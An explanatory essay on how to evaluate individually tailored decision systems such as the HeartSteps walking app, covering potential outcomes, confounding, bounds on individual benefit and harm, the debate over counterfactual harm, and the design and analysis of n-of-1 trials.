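# Validating individually tailored AI decisions when no population trial can check them

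## What tailored policies are and what a trial measures

A tailored decision system is software that chooses an action for one person at a time, using what it has recorded about that person, and chooses again as the person responds. The action may be a drug, a dose, an exercise, a message or a piece of advice. Doctors have always adjusted treatment to the patient, and statisticians have worked for decades on ways to check whether this helps. The usual test in medicine, the randomised trial, compares one fixed treatment with another across a large group of people, but a tailored system may never give two people the same treatment.

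HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking, is a simple example. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a version for people with stage 1 hypertension, a mild form of high blood pressure. Five times a day for 90 days, at times the user has picked, the app chooses between two actions, sending a suggestion to be active or sending nothing. It bases the choice on the user's situation, which consists of their location, the temperature, their steps in the past half hour and on the previous day, how active they have been around that hour over the last week, and how many prompts the app has sent recently. The outcome is the number of steps the user takes in the next 30 minutes.

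A policy is the rule that connects the situation to the action. It may assign one action to each situation, or it may give each action a probability, as HeartSteps does. We can write a policy as a function π(a | h), the probability of taking action a when the person's recorded history, up to and including the present, is h. "Prompt everybody every time" is a policy too, and so is a doctor's habit of raising a dose when the last one did too little. Computer scientists call this a target policy, while statisticians who study treatment over time call it a dynamic treatment regime (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

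The decisions in a policy are connected, because each action can change how the person responds to the next. Liao and colleagues point out that a prompt tends to increase activity immediately but do harm later, as users get used to the messages or tired of them. An app that tried only to increase steps over the next half hour would probably send too many prompts.

### Potential outcomes

For a single decision at a single moment, each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the number of steps they would take after a prompt, and Y(0), the number they would take without one. The individual effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0), for that person. The average effect is the mean of the individual effects over a stated group. The example below uses six invented people.

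| Person | Steps if prompted | Steps if not prompted | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 500 | 300 | +200 |
| Ben | 400 | 200 | +200 |
| Carla | 350 | 150 | +200 |
| Dev | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Elif | 250 | 350 | −100 |
| Femi | 200 | 400 | −200 |
| Average | 350 | 300 | +50 |

Prompts help three of the six, make no difference to Dev, and put Elif and Femi off a walk they would otherwise have taken.

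No one can fill in such a table with real observations, because Ana either gets a prompt at 12:30 on Tuesday or does not, and only one of the two outcomes occurs. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference and described two ways around it. One is to assume that things stay the same from one try to the next. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off can reasonably claim to know both outcomes, unless the light was already flickering by itself. The other is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect in a single case, using some people to learn the mean of Y(1) and different people to learn the mean of Y(0). Population trials take this second approach, which works only if the two groups are comparable.

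### Confounding and randomisation

People who get a prompt often differ from those who don't. Suppose a coach used to decide who got a prompt, and picked Dev, Elif and Femi, the three people who walk most anyway. In the coach's records, the prompted people would average about 283 steps and the others about 217. An analyst who compared the two averages would credit the prompts with about 67 extra steps, even though the prompts reduced these three people's steps by an average of 100.

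This distortion is called confounding, and it occurs when some factor, here a habit of walking, influences both the action and the outcome. If the records include the habit, the analyst can compare people with similar habits. If they don't, the confounding is hidden, and more records of the same kind will not remove it. Confounding can also make a life-saving drug look harmful, and a doctor who mistook that association for an effect would withhold the drug. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, gives an example in which aspirin halves the risk of death, yet people who take it die one and a half times as often as those who do not, because doctors prescribe it mostly to patients at high risk.

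Randomisation deals with this by leaving the choice to chance. A coin flip is unrelated to anyone's walking habits, so the prompted and unprompted groups differ only by luck. Hernán and Robins imagine research assistants who misunderstand their instructions and treat the wrong group. If a coin flip formed the groups, the mistake does not change the expected result, because the groups are interchangeable.

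Luck still matters when numbers are small. There are 20 ways to divide the six people into three prompted and three unprompted, including the coach's choice. The difference between the groups, averaged over all 20, is exactly the true 50 steps, but single draws range from −33 to +133. With thousands of people, a random draw would land close to 50, while a coach who applied the same habit would still get 67.

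### What a two-arm trial leaves unknown

A trial with two arms, one for each treatment, therefore measures one narrow quantity well. *Joint Estimation of Marginal and Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) describes it as the average effect of assigning the new treatment rather than the control in the trial population. This average covers only the people who enrolled. It is also an effect of assignment, so a participant who ignores every prompt still counts as prompted.

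The averages would still be 350 and 300 steps if each of the six people gained exactly 50, and tailoring would then be pointless. But given the individual effects in the table, prompting only Ana, Ben and Carla would raise the average by 100 steps to 400, twice the gain from prompting everybody.

*Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a treatment saves 20% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so that 80% survive with it and 60% without. A treatment that saved 40% and killed 20% would produce the same two survival rates. A trial that measured only survival in the two arms couldn't tell these treatments apart, however many patients it enrolled. An average effect of zero can also result from benefits and harms that cancel out. In Hernán and Robins's main example, also hypothetical, ten members of a family of 20 would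 die if everyone had a heart transplant and ten would die if no one did, but the transplant would save six members of the family and kill six others.

Researchers can break down a trial's average by comparing people who share a recorded trait, such as age or blood pressure. This can be very useful, but each result is still an average over people who may differ in everything that wasn't recorded. *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"* (Vegetabile, 2021) gives an artificial example in which a person's effect is 1, plus a recorded trait, plus an unrecorded one. When the two traits offset each other in the right proportion, the average effect is 1 at every value of the recorded trait, so the treatment looks equally good for everybody. Yet with the spread chosen for the unrecorded trait, the individual effect is below zero for about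 36% of people, and randomising the treatment would not reveal them.

Dividing the data into finer groups also increases the risk of overfitting, which means learning chance patterns that do not recur in new data. For example, a user might beat their usual step count half the time whether or not the app prompts them. There is a 1 in 32 chance that this user will beat it after all five of five prompts on warm evenings. If the app sorts its records into 40 separate situations with five prompts in each, there is about a 72% chance that at least one situation will have a perfect record. If the app then chooses to prompt in that situation, the user will still have only a 50% chance of beating their usual count after each new prompt.

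Tailored systems are very vulnerable to this because they have so little data on each person. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, treat that scarcity as one of the two main obstacles to using learning systems with people. The data are also noisy. Liao and colleagues mention that a wristband can count stray hand movements as steps. Large medical trials have the same problem. Earlier work cited in *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (2026) found that statistical models which let a treatment's effect vary with patients' traits overestimated how much the effect differed between patients and tended to direct treatment to the wrong ones.

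### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether a tailored system "works" may mean any of three things.

They may be asking whether an action works on average. For the six people it does, by 50 steps. Even this average should be reported with when it was measured, because in the first HeartSteps study the effect of a suggestion shrank the longer people had been taking part.

Or they may be asking whether the policy does better on average than some alternative. The value of a policy is the average outcome a stated population would have if the policy were followed. In the table, prompting nobody has a value of 300 steps and prompting everybody 350. The coach's policy of prompting Dev, Elif and Femi has a value of 250, so it does worse than prompting nobody, even though prompting everybody helps on average. The result also depends on the alternative chosen. Zhou, Fukuoka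 and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals*, assigned 64 people either to step goals that an algorithm kept adjusting or to a steady goal of 10,000 steps a day. Their trial compared two ways of setting goals, and would have answered a different question if the control group had no goal. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (Shahn and Stensrud, 2026) compares average outcomes under "treat all", "treat none" and usual care, in which physicians use their own judgement, to work out how often a physician's personal strategy could be beating the better of the two blanket rules.

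A patient wants to know whether a recommendation helped them, and the policy's value doesn't show this. Suppose a policy prompts Ana, Ben, Carla and Elif. Its value is 383 steps, clearly better than prompting everybody, but the prompt reduces Elif's steps by 100. A good outcome after a prompt doesn't show that the prompt helped either, since Dev would walk 400 steps with or without one.

An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence on the others. A trial showing that walking prompts work is little evidence that an app that chooses when to send them does better than a timer. If a trial shows that the app does beat the timer, it still doesn't identify which users the app helped. It is also a mistake to reject a policy because it failed one person, since even the best available policy can make the wrong decision for some people.

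### Why an ordinary trial may be unavailable

An ordinary trial can compare a treatment with an alternative only if the treatment stays the same for long enough and in enough people. A tailored system may have no such treatment.

A tailored policy can produce too many possible sequences of decisions for any trial to give each one its own arm. HeartSteps, for example, makes 20 yes-or-no decisions in four days, and these can come out in 2^20, or 1,048,576, different ways. Over its full 90 days it makes 450 decisions, and the number of possible sequences has 136 digits. Two participants who both "had the app" may therefore have received quite different treatment. Researchers can still randomise people between whole policies.

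The system may also keep changing. Gazi and colleagues report that HeartSteps has been deployed four times, first with sedentary adults, then twice with people with hypertension, and most recently with people with obesity. Over these deployments the team dropped suggestions that did not work, added sensors and changed the outcome the app was meant to improve. In a clinical trial, the designers often have to fix every component beforehand, including the learning algorithm, because a change partway through would invalidate the results. By the time the results are published, the version tested may no longer be in use.

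In other cases there are too few people for a trial. A condition may be so rare that there aren't enough willing patients to fill two arms of useful size. Or a treatment may be made for one person, such as a drug designed for a mutation that nobody else is known to carry, so there is no second patient for the other arm.

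## Whether a recommendation helped one particular person

Suppose an app advises Maya, who has back pain, to do a set of exercises, and she recovers after doing them for six weeks. Her recovery doesn't show that the advice helped, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the same six weeks without the exercises. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it remains even after the treatment is over.

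### Other reasons for getting better

Many people with back pain recover without doing anything. Conditions that last also have good and bad spells. *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine* points out that symptoms and the apparent response to treatment can vary substantially in the same person over time.

People also tend to look for help when they feel worst. Say Maya's pain varies from week to week around an average of 5 out of 10, and one week's score has no bearing on the next. If she opens the app in a week when her pain is at 8, we should expect about 5 the week after, whatever the app recommends. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is a particular problem for tailored systems because many change their advice when a person is doing badly. If an app tries something new after every bad week, the person will usually improve afterward,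 even if none of the advice works.

Maya may also feel better because she expects to, which is a placebo response. In that case getting advice helped her, but other advice might have helped just as much. Whether we should credit the exercises depends on whether we compare them with no advice or different advice.

A randomised trial can account for natural recovery and regression to the mean in a group, because both happen in each arm. If the control group gets something equally convincing, the placebo response should be similar too. But the result is an average, so it doesn't show whether the recommendation helped Maya.

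### How far a trial narrows the answer

Suppose that in a trial 50% of people recover with the exercises and 30% recover without them. If we assume that each person's outcome under each option is fixed, there are four types of people. The exercises help those who recover only with them and harm those who recover only without them. The other two types recover either way or not at all.

The 50% who recover with the exercises are those who benefit plus those who recover either way. The 30% who recover without them are those harmed plus, again, those who recover either way. Subtracting one from the other leaves benefit − harm = 20%. Harm can't be negative, so at least 20% benefit. Nobody can benefit without recovering with the exercises, so at most 50% do. Harm is always 20 points lower than benefit, which puts it between 0% and 30%. Both extremes are possible:

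| Type of person | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers only with the exercises | 20% | 50% |
| Recovers only without them | 0% | 30% |
| Recovers either way | 30% | 0% |
| Does not recover either way | 50% | 20% |

Each column gives recovery rates of 50% and 30%, and so does any mixture of the two, so a larger trial would not narrow the ranges. If a share p recovers with treatment and a share q without it, the share who benefit is at least p − q (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q. The upper limit includes 1 − q because only people who would not have recovered untreated can benefit.

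Maya did the exercises and recovered. In the trial, 50% of the exercise group recovered, and between 20% and 50% of the group recovered because of the exercises. So if Maya resembles the people in the trial, the chance that she recovered because of the exercises is between 40% and 100%. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) gives the general version of this calculation. If she had not recovered, the chance that the exercises prevented her recovery would be between 0% and 60%.

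The ranges shrink to a single number only when one option's outcome is certain. If nobody recovered without the exercises, for example, the exercises would have caused every recovery among people who did them. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn call such certainty "a most unusual state of affairs" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023).

Recorded traits can narrow the ranges without reducing them to single values. Suppose half the people in the trial are young, and 80% of them recover with the exercises and 20% without. Among the older half, 20% recover with the exercises and 40% without. The overall rates are still 50% and 30%. But the exercises must harm at least 20% of the older people, so the range for harm over the whole trial becomes 10% to 30%.

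### Learning from what people choose

In *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), Scott Mueller and the computer scientist Judea Pearl argue that people's own choices can narrow the ranges further. People often take or refuse a drug for reasons related to how it will affect them, such as how ill they feel. These reasons normally cause confounding, but Mueller and Pearl treat them as information. In their invented example, researchers test a drug for a deadly disease in a randomised trial and then survey patients who were free to choose whether to take it.

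| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Survived in the trial with the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Survived in the trial without it | 21% | 21% |
| Chose the drug in the survey | 70% | 70% |
| Survived, among those who chose it | 27% | 70% |
| Survived, among those who avoided it | 70% | 70% |

Men and women had the same results in the trial, but adding the survey data reveals a difference. In the survey, 30% of men avoided the drug and 70% of those survived, so men who avoid the drug and live make up 21% of all men. This equals the survival rate among untreated men in the trial. The untreated survivors must therefore all be men who would have avoided the drug, and every man who would have chosen it died without it. Likewise, men who choose the drug and live make up 49% of all men, which equals the survival rate among treated men in the trial, so all the men who would have avoided the drug died when they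 got it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%. The same steps show that it saves 28% of women and kills none.

The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that the trial and the survey cover the same kind of people, and that a drug works the same way whether a patient chose it or a researcher assigned it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on the second assumption, since joining a study creates fears and expectations. Dawid and Senn find the first highly implausible. They cite the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, which consisted of two trials with nearly identical protocols. Patients in the two trials differed in important ways from the start, and those who took the same drug, lumiracoxib, had different outcomes in each trial. If two such similar trials don't match, a trial and a survey probably won't either. The numbers in the example are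 also unusually convenient. With most data, the survey would narrow the ranges without giving an exact answer.

### Whether the decision should depend on it

Both sides accept that a trial's average leaves individual benefit and harm open. They disagree about whether this should affect what a doctor does.

Mueller and Pearl describe a hypothetical drug trial in which 10% of patients die in each arm. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. They think which of these is true matters a great deal to a patient. If the drug also relieved pain, anyone would take it in the first case, but people who could bear the pain would be afraid to take it in the second. They want personal decisions to account for the chances of benefit and harm separately, not only the difference between them.

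Dawid and Senn say the doctor should compare the expected outcomes with and without treatment, given everything known about the patient, and choose the better option. By this standard the two drugs are equally safe for a patient who cannot tell which group he belongs to, because with either drug he has a 10% chance of dying whether he takes it or not. They also doubt that potential outcomes exist at all unless the world is fully deterministic, but their case requires only that nobody can use information they don't have.

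Dawid and Senn's main objection is that weighing benefit against harm for each person can lead to more deaths. Suppose a doctor treats only when the chance of benefit is more than three times the chance of harm, a rule they adapt from an earlier argument by Mueller and Pearl. Men in the example have a 49% chance of benefit and a 21% chance of harm, so the doctor would withhold the drug. Then 21% of men would survive, compared with 49% if they all took it. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

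But giving the drug to every man is not the best policy either, because 70% survive if the doctor lets each man choose. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, use this to resolve much of the dispute. They treat the patient's intention as one more recorded trait and calculate the average effect for each group. The drug raises survival by 70 percentage points among men who want it and lowers survival by 70 points among men who don't. An ordinary comparison of averages therefore reveals both the harm and who is at risk. They prove more generally that, given the same data, the bounds on individual harm reveal some harm exactly when the average effect is harmful in at least one of the two groups. So Mueller and Pearl are right that records of people's choices can be valuable, but a doctor can use those records without estimating anybody's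 individual effect. An app could do something similar by asking users what they were inclined to do before it gave its advice.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "harm". In an earlier paper, *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (2023), Sarvet and Stensrud separate two meanings. A treatment causes a patient counterfactual harm if that patient would have done better without it, and interventionist harm if people with the same known features do worse on it on average. In Maya's trial, the exercises might cause counterfactual harm to as many as 30% of people, but recommending the exercises to everyone would cause no interventionist harm if nothing else is known about those people.

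Medical practice seems closer to the second meaning. When two treatments do equally well in trials, a doctor who prescribes either is following the accepted standard of care, even though some patients would have done better on the other. In American malpractice cases, courts ask whether a bad outcome would have happened "but for" the doctor's actions, which sounds like the first meaning. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that if courts require certainty, ordinary predictions would lead to the same verdicts, because the patient would have to be certain to live without the treatment and certain to die with it. They say they favour neither approach, but warn that a policy that gives extra weight to counterfactual harm will generally let more people die, and that nobody can observe afterwards how much of this harm it prevented.

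They also complain, as do Dawid and Senn, that the ranges are usually too wide to help with decisions. This seems overstated. Watson and Beckers return to an example in which Dawid and Senn found a 28% to 40% chance of benefit and a 0% to 12% chance of harm. Even in the worst case, benefit (40%) is more than three times as likely as harm (12%), so the cautious doctor should treat. For Maya's exercises, the worst case is a 50% chance of benefit and a 30% chance of harm, so anyone who counts a harm as up to 1.6 times as bad as a benefit is good can recommend them without knowing the exact chances.

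### Harm by chance

So far we have assumed that each person has a fixed outcome under each option. If outcomes depend partly on luck, even a treatment that improves everyone's chances can "harm" some people.

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) illustrates this with two guns. One kills the player with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7, so anyone forced to play should choose the second. But if the guns fire independently, switching from the first gun to the second saves a player who would have died in 6 cases out of 42 and kills a player who would have lived in 5 out of 42. Someone who gives each death caused by switching twice the weight of each life saved would stay with the more dangerous gun.

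Gelman and Mikhaeil then give a medical case with the same numbers. One snakebite antidote fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and another fails in the 1/7 who have a different, unrelated condition. Here, switching from the first antidote to the second would kill particular people whom the first would have saved, so reluctance to switch is easier to understand. They recommend averaging over each person's possible chance outcomes before weighing benefits against harms. In the gun example, switching to the second gun then raises everyone's chance of survival from 5/6 to 6/7, so the absurd recommendation no longer follows.

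Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the extra weight on harm. They prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if we define them over both potential outcomes, not only the one that occurs. They also reuse the roulette numbers for a judge who can release a suspect or demand cash bail. Bail would prevent a new arrest for about 14% of suspects and cause one for about 12%, and the judge might reasonably care more about the harm the state causes. Their argument is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't make the harm observable, and a trial still can't show how often it happens.

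### Different outcomes and different responses

Researchers have to know whether people's outcomes differ because they respond differently to treatment or only by chance. Senn has long argued that the usual trial, in which each person goes through one treatment period, can't show this.

We can split a person's score in one period into parts:

- without treatment: m + P + e
- with treatment: m + t + P + D + e

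Here m is the average untreated score and t is the average effect. P is how far this person's usual score is from the average, and D is how far their lasting response to treatment is from the average effect. The last term, e, is ordinary fluctuation, which differs in every period. Tailoring to a person's own response can help only if D varies between people.

If P and D are unrelated to e, the variance of scores (how spread out they are) is Var(P) + Var(e) in the untreated arm. In the treated arm it is Var(P) + Var(D) + 2Cov(P, D) + Var(e), where Cov(P, D) is positive if people with high usual scores respond more and negative if they respond less. A trial with one period per person gives only these two totals. Even if the treatment has the same effect on everyone, outcomes among treated patients may vary widely because of P and e.

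Comparing the two totals helps a little. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, a review of published trials, found that in most of them the spread of outcomes hardly changed or fell under treatment. It concludes that a constant effect is a reasonable assumption in most trials. But the spread can also stay about the same when people respond very differently. The six people who received walking prompts in the earlier example had individual effects from −200 to +200 steps, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 161. Yet the standard deviation of their step counts was 100 with prompts and 96 without, because those who walked least without prompts gained most from them.

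Giving each person one treated and one untreated period removes P, since it is the same in both. *Causal Inference in the Age of Decision Medicine* describes such a crossover design as a way around the fundamental problem of causal inference if everything else relevant stays constant. However, the difference between the two periods is t + D plus the difference between two fluctuations, and its variance is Var(D) + 2Var(e), so a single pair of periods can't separate a person's lasting response from chance fluctuations.

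Suppose a drug improves scores by 5 points on average, and the differences between people's treated and untreated periods follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 14 points. About 36% of people will then score worse on the drug. The drug might really be bad for these people, but it could equally be that everybody gains exactly 5 points and each period's score fluctuates by chance with a standard deviation of 10. Only a second pair of periods would distinguish the two explanations. Under the first, the same 36% would do worse again, while under the second only about 13% of people would do worse both times.

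With repeated pairs, the variance of one person's differences estimates 2Var(e). Subtracting this from the variance between people leaves Var(D), if effects don't carry over from one period to the next and the person's condition is otherwise stable. Dawid and Senn describe a study by Shumaker and Metzler that compared two formulations of a drug by giving each person both formulations twice. The study found no evidence that the difference between the formulations varied from person to person. The average over everyone was therefore a better guide to an individual than their own measurements.

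Many trial reports nevertheless sort patients into "responders" and "non-responders" after one period. Senn and two colleagues criticise this practice in Alzheimer's research in *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*. A treatment can produce extra responders by moving borderline patients slightly over a threshold. Suppose a responder is anyone whose score improves by at least 5 points, and scores improve on average by 0 points with a placebo and 2 with a drug, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. Then 31% of the placebo group and 38% of the drug group are responders, even if the drug gives every patient the same 2 points. When critics defended responder analyses, Liu, Senn and Howard (2025) repeated in *Response to letter to the editor* that the usual trial design makes it impossible to measure how much of the variation within a person is due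 to treatment.

### Does group evidence leave out the patient?

Some philosophers of medicine conclude more broadly that doctors should test treatments on the individual patient more often. Large randomised trials and combinations of them rank as medicine's best evidence, but they estimate average effects. The effect on one patient depends on their genes, their surroundings and how both interact with the treatment. For instance, people who inherit a certain enzyme deficiency are more than ten times as sensitive to the effect of one leukaemia drug on their bone marrow, so an average dose is a poor guide for them. Genetic research has given less clear results for more complex conditions such as asthma. Researchers have reported links between dozens of gene variants and the response to common asthma drugs, but later studies often fail to confirm them.

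The best objection is that this argument takes for granted how much people's responses differ. One version treats the spread of outcomes in a trial's treated group as the spread of individual responses, which is the error Senn warns against. The failed genetic findings might mean that the interactions are too complicated to detect, as the philosophers suggest, but they might also mean that most are too small to matter. If lasting differences between patients are small, a doctor who ignores the group average in favour of one patient's noisy record will make worse decisions for that patient.

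Testing the patient directly also relies on averages. If Maya alternated weeks with and without the exercises, she would be averaging over her own weeks, and using the result to decide about next week would assume that she will respond as she did before. For a stable condition, this is often more reasonable than assuming that she responds as other people do, but it is still an inference from one set of cases to another.

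## Trials run within a single person

An n-of-1 trial is an experiment in which one person receives the compared treatments in alternating periods, usually in random order. The "n" stands for the number of people in a study. The trial randomly assigns treatments to days or weeks of one person's life, rather than to different people as in an ordinary trial, and the result is an average effect over those periods.

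Researchers ran trials within a single person long before these were called N-of-1 trials. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* describes how Cushny and Peebles gave inmates of an asylum in Kalamazoo each of three possible sleeping drugs on several occasions, with untreated nights in between. The term dates from the 1980s, when a group at McMaster University in Canada began offering such trials to patients.

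### From coin flip to decision

Suppose Omar has had nerve pain for years and wants to know whether a drug is helping him. He and his doctor plan five pairs of weeks. In each pair, Omar takes the drug one week and a placebo the other, and a pharmacist flips a coin to decide which comes first. The pharmacist supplies tablets that look identical and keeps the order secret from Omar and his doctor. This is called blinding, and it stops Omar's hopes for the drug from affecting one week's pain scores more than the other's.

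Every evening Omar rates his pain from 0 to 10. He and the doctor choose this outcome before they start, since anyone who compares ten outcomes afterwards will often find one that favours the drug by chance. Because the drug takes time to leave his body, they could leave a few days without treatment between periods (a washout), or continue without a break and ignore the scores from the first few days of each period. After ten weeks the pharmacist reveals the order, the doctor compares the two weeks in each pair, and Omar decides whether the benefit is worth the side effects.

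Kravitz and Duan (2022), in *Conduct and Implementation of Personalized Trials in Research and Practice*, list random or balanced order and systematic measurement among the requirements, but treat blinding and washouts as optional. Blinding is impossible when a trial compares massage with exercise, and it is unnecessary if the patient cares only about the total benefit, including any placebo response. Omar needs the placebo because he wants to know whether the drug itself has any effect.

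The best-known case dates from 1986, when Gordon Guyatt and colleagues at McMaster had a 65-year-old patient whose asthma remained uncontrolled on four drugs. In *Determining Optimal Therapy*, they argued that routine treatment resembles an experiment but is very open to bias, and that randomised trials in single patients could solve this. They tested two of the man's drugs, each against a placebo, while he kept a log of his symptoms. According to the medical magazine Proto (2021), Guyatt and the patient both suspected one of the drugs of making him ill, but it was the other, theophylline. If they had acted on their suspicion, they would probably have stopped the wrong drug. Patient Worthy's *N-of-1* (2019) adds that the doctors stopped theophylline after four rounds and that a later trial showed another of his drugs, ipratropium bromide, was helping. Guyatt recalls that the patient was "100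 times better" without theophylline.

### Ruling out luck

Here are Omar's average pain scores, which are invented.

| Pair | Drug week | Placebo week | Benefit of drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Average | 4.4 | 6.2 | 1.8 |

The drug week was better in all five pairs. If the drug did nothing, Omar would have had the same ten scores whatever he took, and the coin flips would only have decided which week in each pair was labelled "drug". Five flips can come out in 2^5 = 32 equally likely ways, and only one of them puts the label on the better week every time, so luck would produce a result this good with probability 1/32, or about 0.03. This is called a one-sided p-value because it counts only results that favour the drug, and the method is called a randomisation test. It assumes that the coin was fair but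 makes no assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

With four pairs there are 16 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06. A four-pair trial analysed this way cannot get below the conventional limit of 0.05, however large the improvement. If we also count equally strong results in the other direction, Omar's p-value doubles to 1/16, and he would need a sixth pair to get below 0.05.

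One bad week can raise the p-value considerably. If Omar had felt 1 point worse on the drug in the second pair instead of 1 point better, the average benefit would fall only to 1.4 points, but three of the 32 orders would give an average at least that high, and the p-value would rise to 0.09. Short trials also miss many real effects. If a drug gives the better week in 80% of pairs, it will do so in all five pairs only about a third of the time.

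The test must count only the treatment orders that the randomisation could have produced. Kravitz and Duan point out that unrestricted randomisation can lead to awkward sequences such as AAAABBAA. They note that researchers running a four-week trial could allow only ABBA and BAAB. This restriction is sensible, but with two possible orders the p-value can't fall below 1/2. Researchers who restrict the order this much must either repeat the block several times or rely on a statistical model, whose assumptions may be wrong.

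### Trends, carryover and runs of good days

ABBA is preferable to ABAB because people's conditions drift. Let A be the placebo and B the drug, and suppose Omar's pain falls by 1 point a week on its own. In the order ABAB, he takes the placebo in weeks 1 and 3 and the drug in weeks 2 and 4, so a useless drug looks 1 point better than the placebo. In the order ABBA, he takes the placebo in weeks 1 and 4 and the drug in weeks 2 and 3. The average week number is 2.5 for both, so the trend cancels out. This works only for steady trends. If Omar recovered suddenly after the first week, a useless drug would still look better in the order ABBA.

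Carryover, an effect of one period that lasts into the next, usually makes a benefit look smaller. Suppose a drug lowers Omar's pain by 4 points in the week he takes it and by 2 points in the week after. If he took it all the time, his pain would be 6 points lower. But if he alternates single weeks of drug and placebo, his drug weeks are 4 points better and his placebo weeks 2 points better, so the trial shows a difference of only 2. A washout week after each drug week raises this to 4, which is still too low because he never takes the drug two weeks in a row. Three-week blocks would give the correct 6 if he ignored the first week of each, but with fewer switches, chance would affect the result more. Washouts also leave the patient without treatment that may be helping.

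Guo and Liang (2026), in *Experimental Design When N Equals One*, work out which schedule is best. They assume that the outcome in period t is

Y_t = α + β₁Z_t + β₂Z_{t−1} + … + β_K Z_{t−K+1} + ε_t

where Z is 1 in a treated period and 0 in an untreated one, β₁ is the immediate effect, β₂ is the effect one period later, and so on up to K periods. The last term is chance variation. In Omar's case K = 2, with effects of 4 and 2 points, and the effect of continuous treatment is their sum.

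The best schedule depends on the question. For measuring the effect at one particular delay, the best constant probability of switching is one half, which amounts to flipping a coin in every period. Longer blocks are better for measuring the effect of continuous treatment. If a treatment affects K periods, the best block length among schedules that switch at fixed intervals is about K − 1 + √(K − 1) periods, so a treatment that affects five periods would alternate between six periods on and six off. Blocks of K periods and coin flips in every period both give reasonable precision for many possible questions, and coin flips also did reasonably well in simulations where the model was wrong.

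These results assume that the effects of successive treatments add up, that chance variation in one period is unrelated to chance variation in the next, and that the number of periods is very large. They are therefore more useful for an app that sends hundreds of prompts than for Omar's ten weeks. A fixed schedule also rules out the randomisation test, because there is only one possible order.

The assumption about chance variation often fails because good and bad days tend to come in runs, a pattern statisticians call autocorrelation. If the correlation between one day's score and the next is 0.5, and it halves with each additional day between scores, 30 daily scores contain about as much information about the average as 10 independent ones. An analyst who treats all 30 as independent will be far too confident in the result.

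Sensors make it easier to mistake the number of readings for the sample size. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers tested on themselves whether sleeping four hours or less in a night raises blood sugar. Only one of the two participants provided enough data. A glucose monitor took about 103 readings a day, but the trial had only eight randomised periods of one night each. The planned analysis showed a small increase (p = 0.02). After the researchers adjusted their model, other factors explained most of the variation and the effect of sleep was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.66). Since they made the adjustments after seeing the data, the second result isn't conclusive either. The best protection is to fix the analysis beforehand and to base the sample size on randomised periods rather than readings.

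### Combining one person's results with the group's

Even a well-run trial in one person gives a noisy estimate. *What Ever Happened to N-of-1 Trials?* (Kravitz, Duan and colleagues, 2008) recommends reducing the noise by using results from other people who have tried the same treatment.

Suppose a drug improves a symptom score by 2 points on average, and people's true benefits vary around this average with a variance of 4. One patient's own trial shows a benefit of 8 points, but the trial was short and its error has a variance of 12. The best combined estimate gives her own result a weight of

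4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25

and the group average the remaining 0.75. This gives 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5 points. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls an individual's result towards the group's. It is reasonable here because a benefit of 8 is three standard deviations above the average, and a lucky run of weeks is a more likely explanation than a person that unusual. If she repeated the trial until the error variance fell to 3, her own result would get a weight of 4/7 and the estimate would rise to 5.4. If everyone's true benefit were the same, her own trial would get no weight at all.

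The same arithmetic shows how often a trial would change a patient's decision. If true benefits and errors both follow bell curves, and people should take the drug whenever the combined estimate is above zero, then a patient should stop only if her own result is worse than −6. Only about 2% of people would get such a result, although the drug is bad for about 16%. With the longer trial, about 9% would stop. A short n-of-1 trial of a treatment that usually works is therefore unlikely to change the decision. Such trials are more useful when the group average is close to zero, when people differ a lot, or when a treatment has drawbacks that only a large benefit would justify.

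Shrinkage will underestimate the benefit for a person who really does gain 8 points, and it will be badly wrong for someone who doesn't belong in the comparison group. Daza warns that an average can hide what matters most about an individual. But relying only on each person's own data would mislead more people, at least when trials are short.

How much to shrink depends on how much people really differ. Raman, Balk and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Person-level Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, reviewed and reanalysed published studies in which several people each went through an n-of-1 trial. They concluded that differences in individual response are common and often substantial, and that researchers who had the data to examine them rarely did. This seems to conflict with the review of ordinary trials described earlier, which concluded that a constant effect is a reasonable assumption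 in most of them. But researchers tend to run n-of-1 trials where they already suspect that people respond differently, so both conclusions could be right about the treatments they cover.

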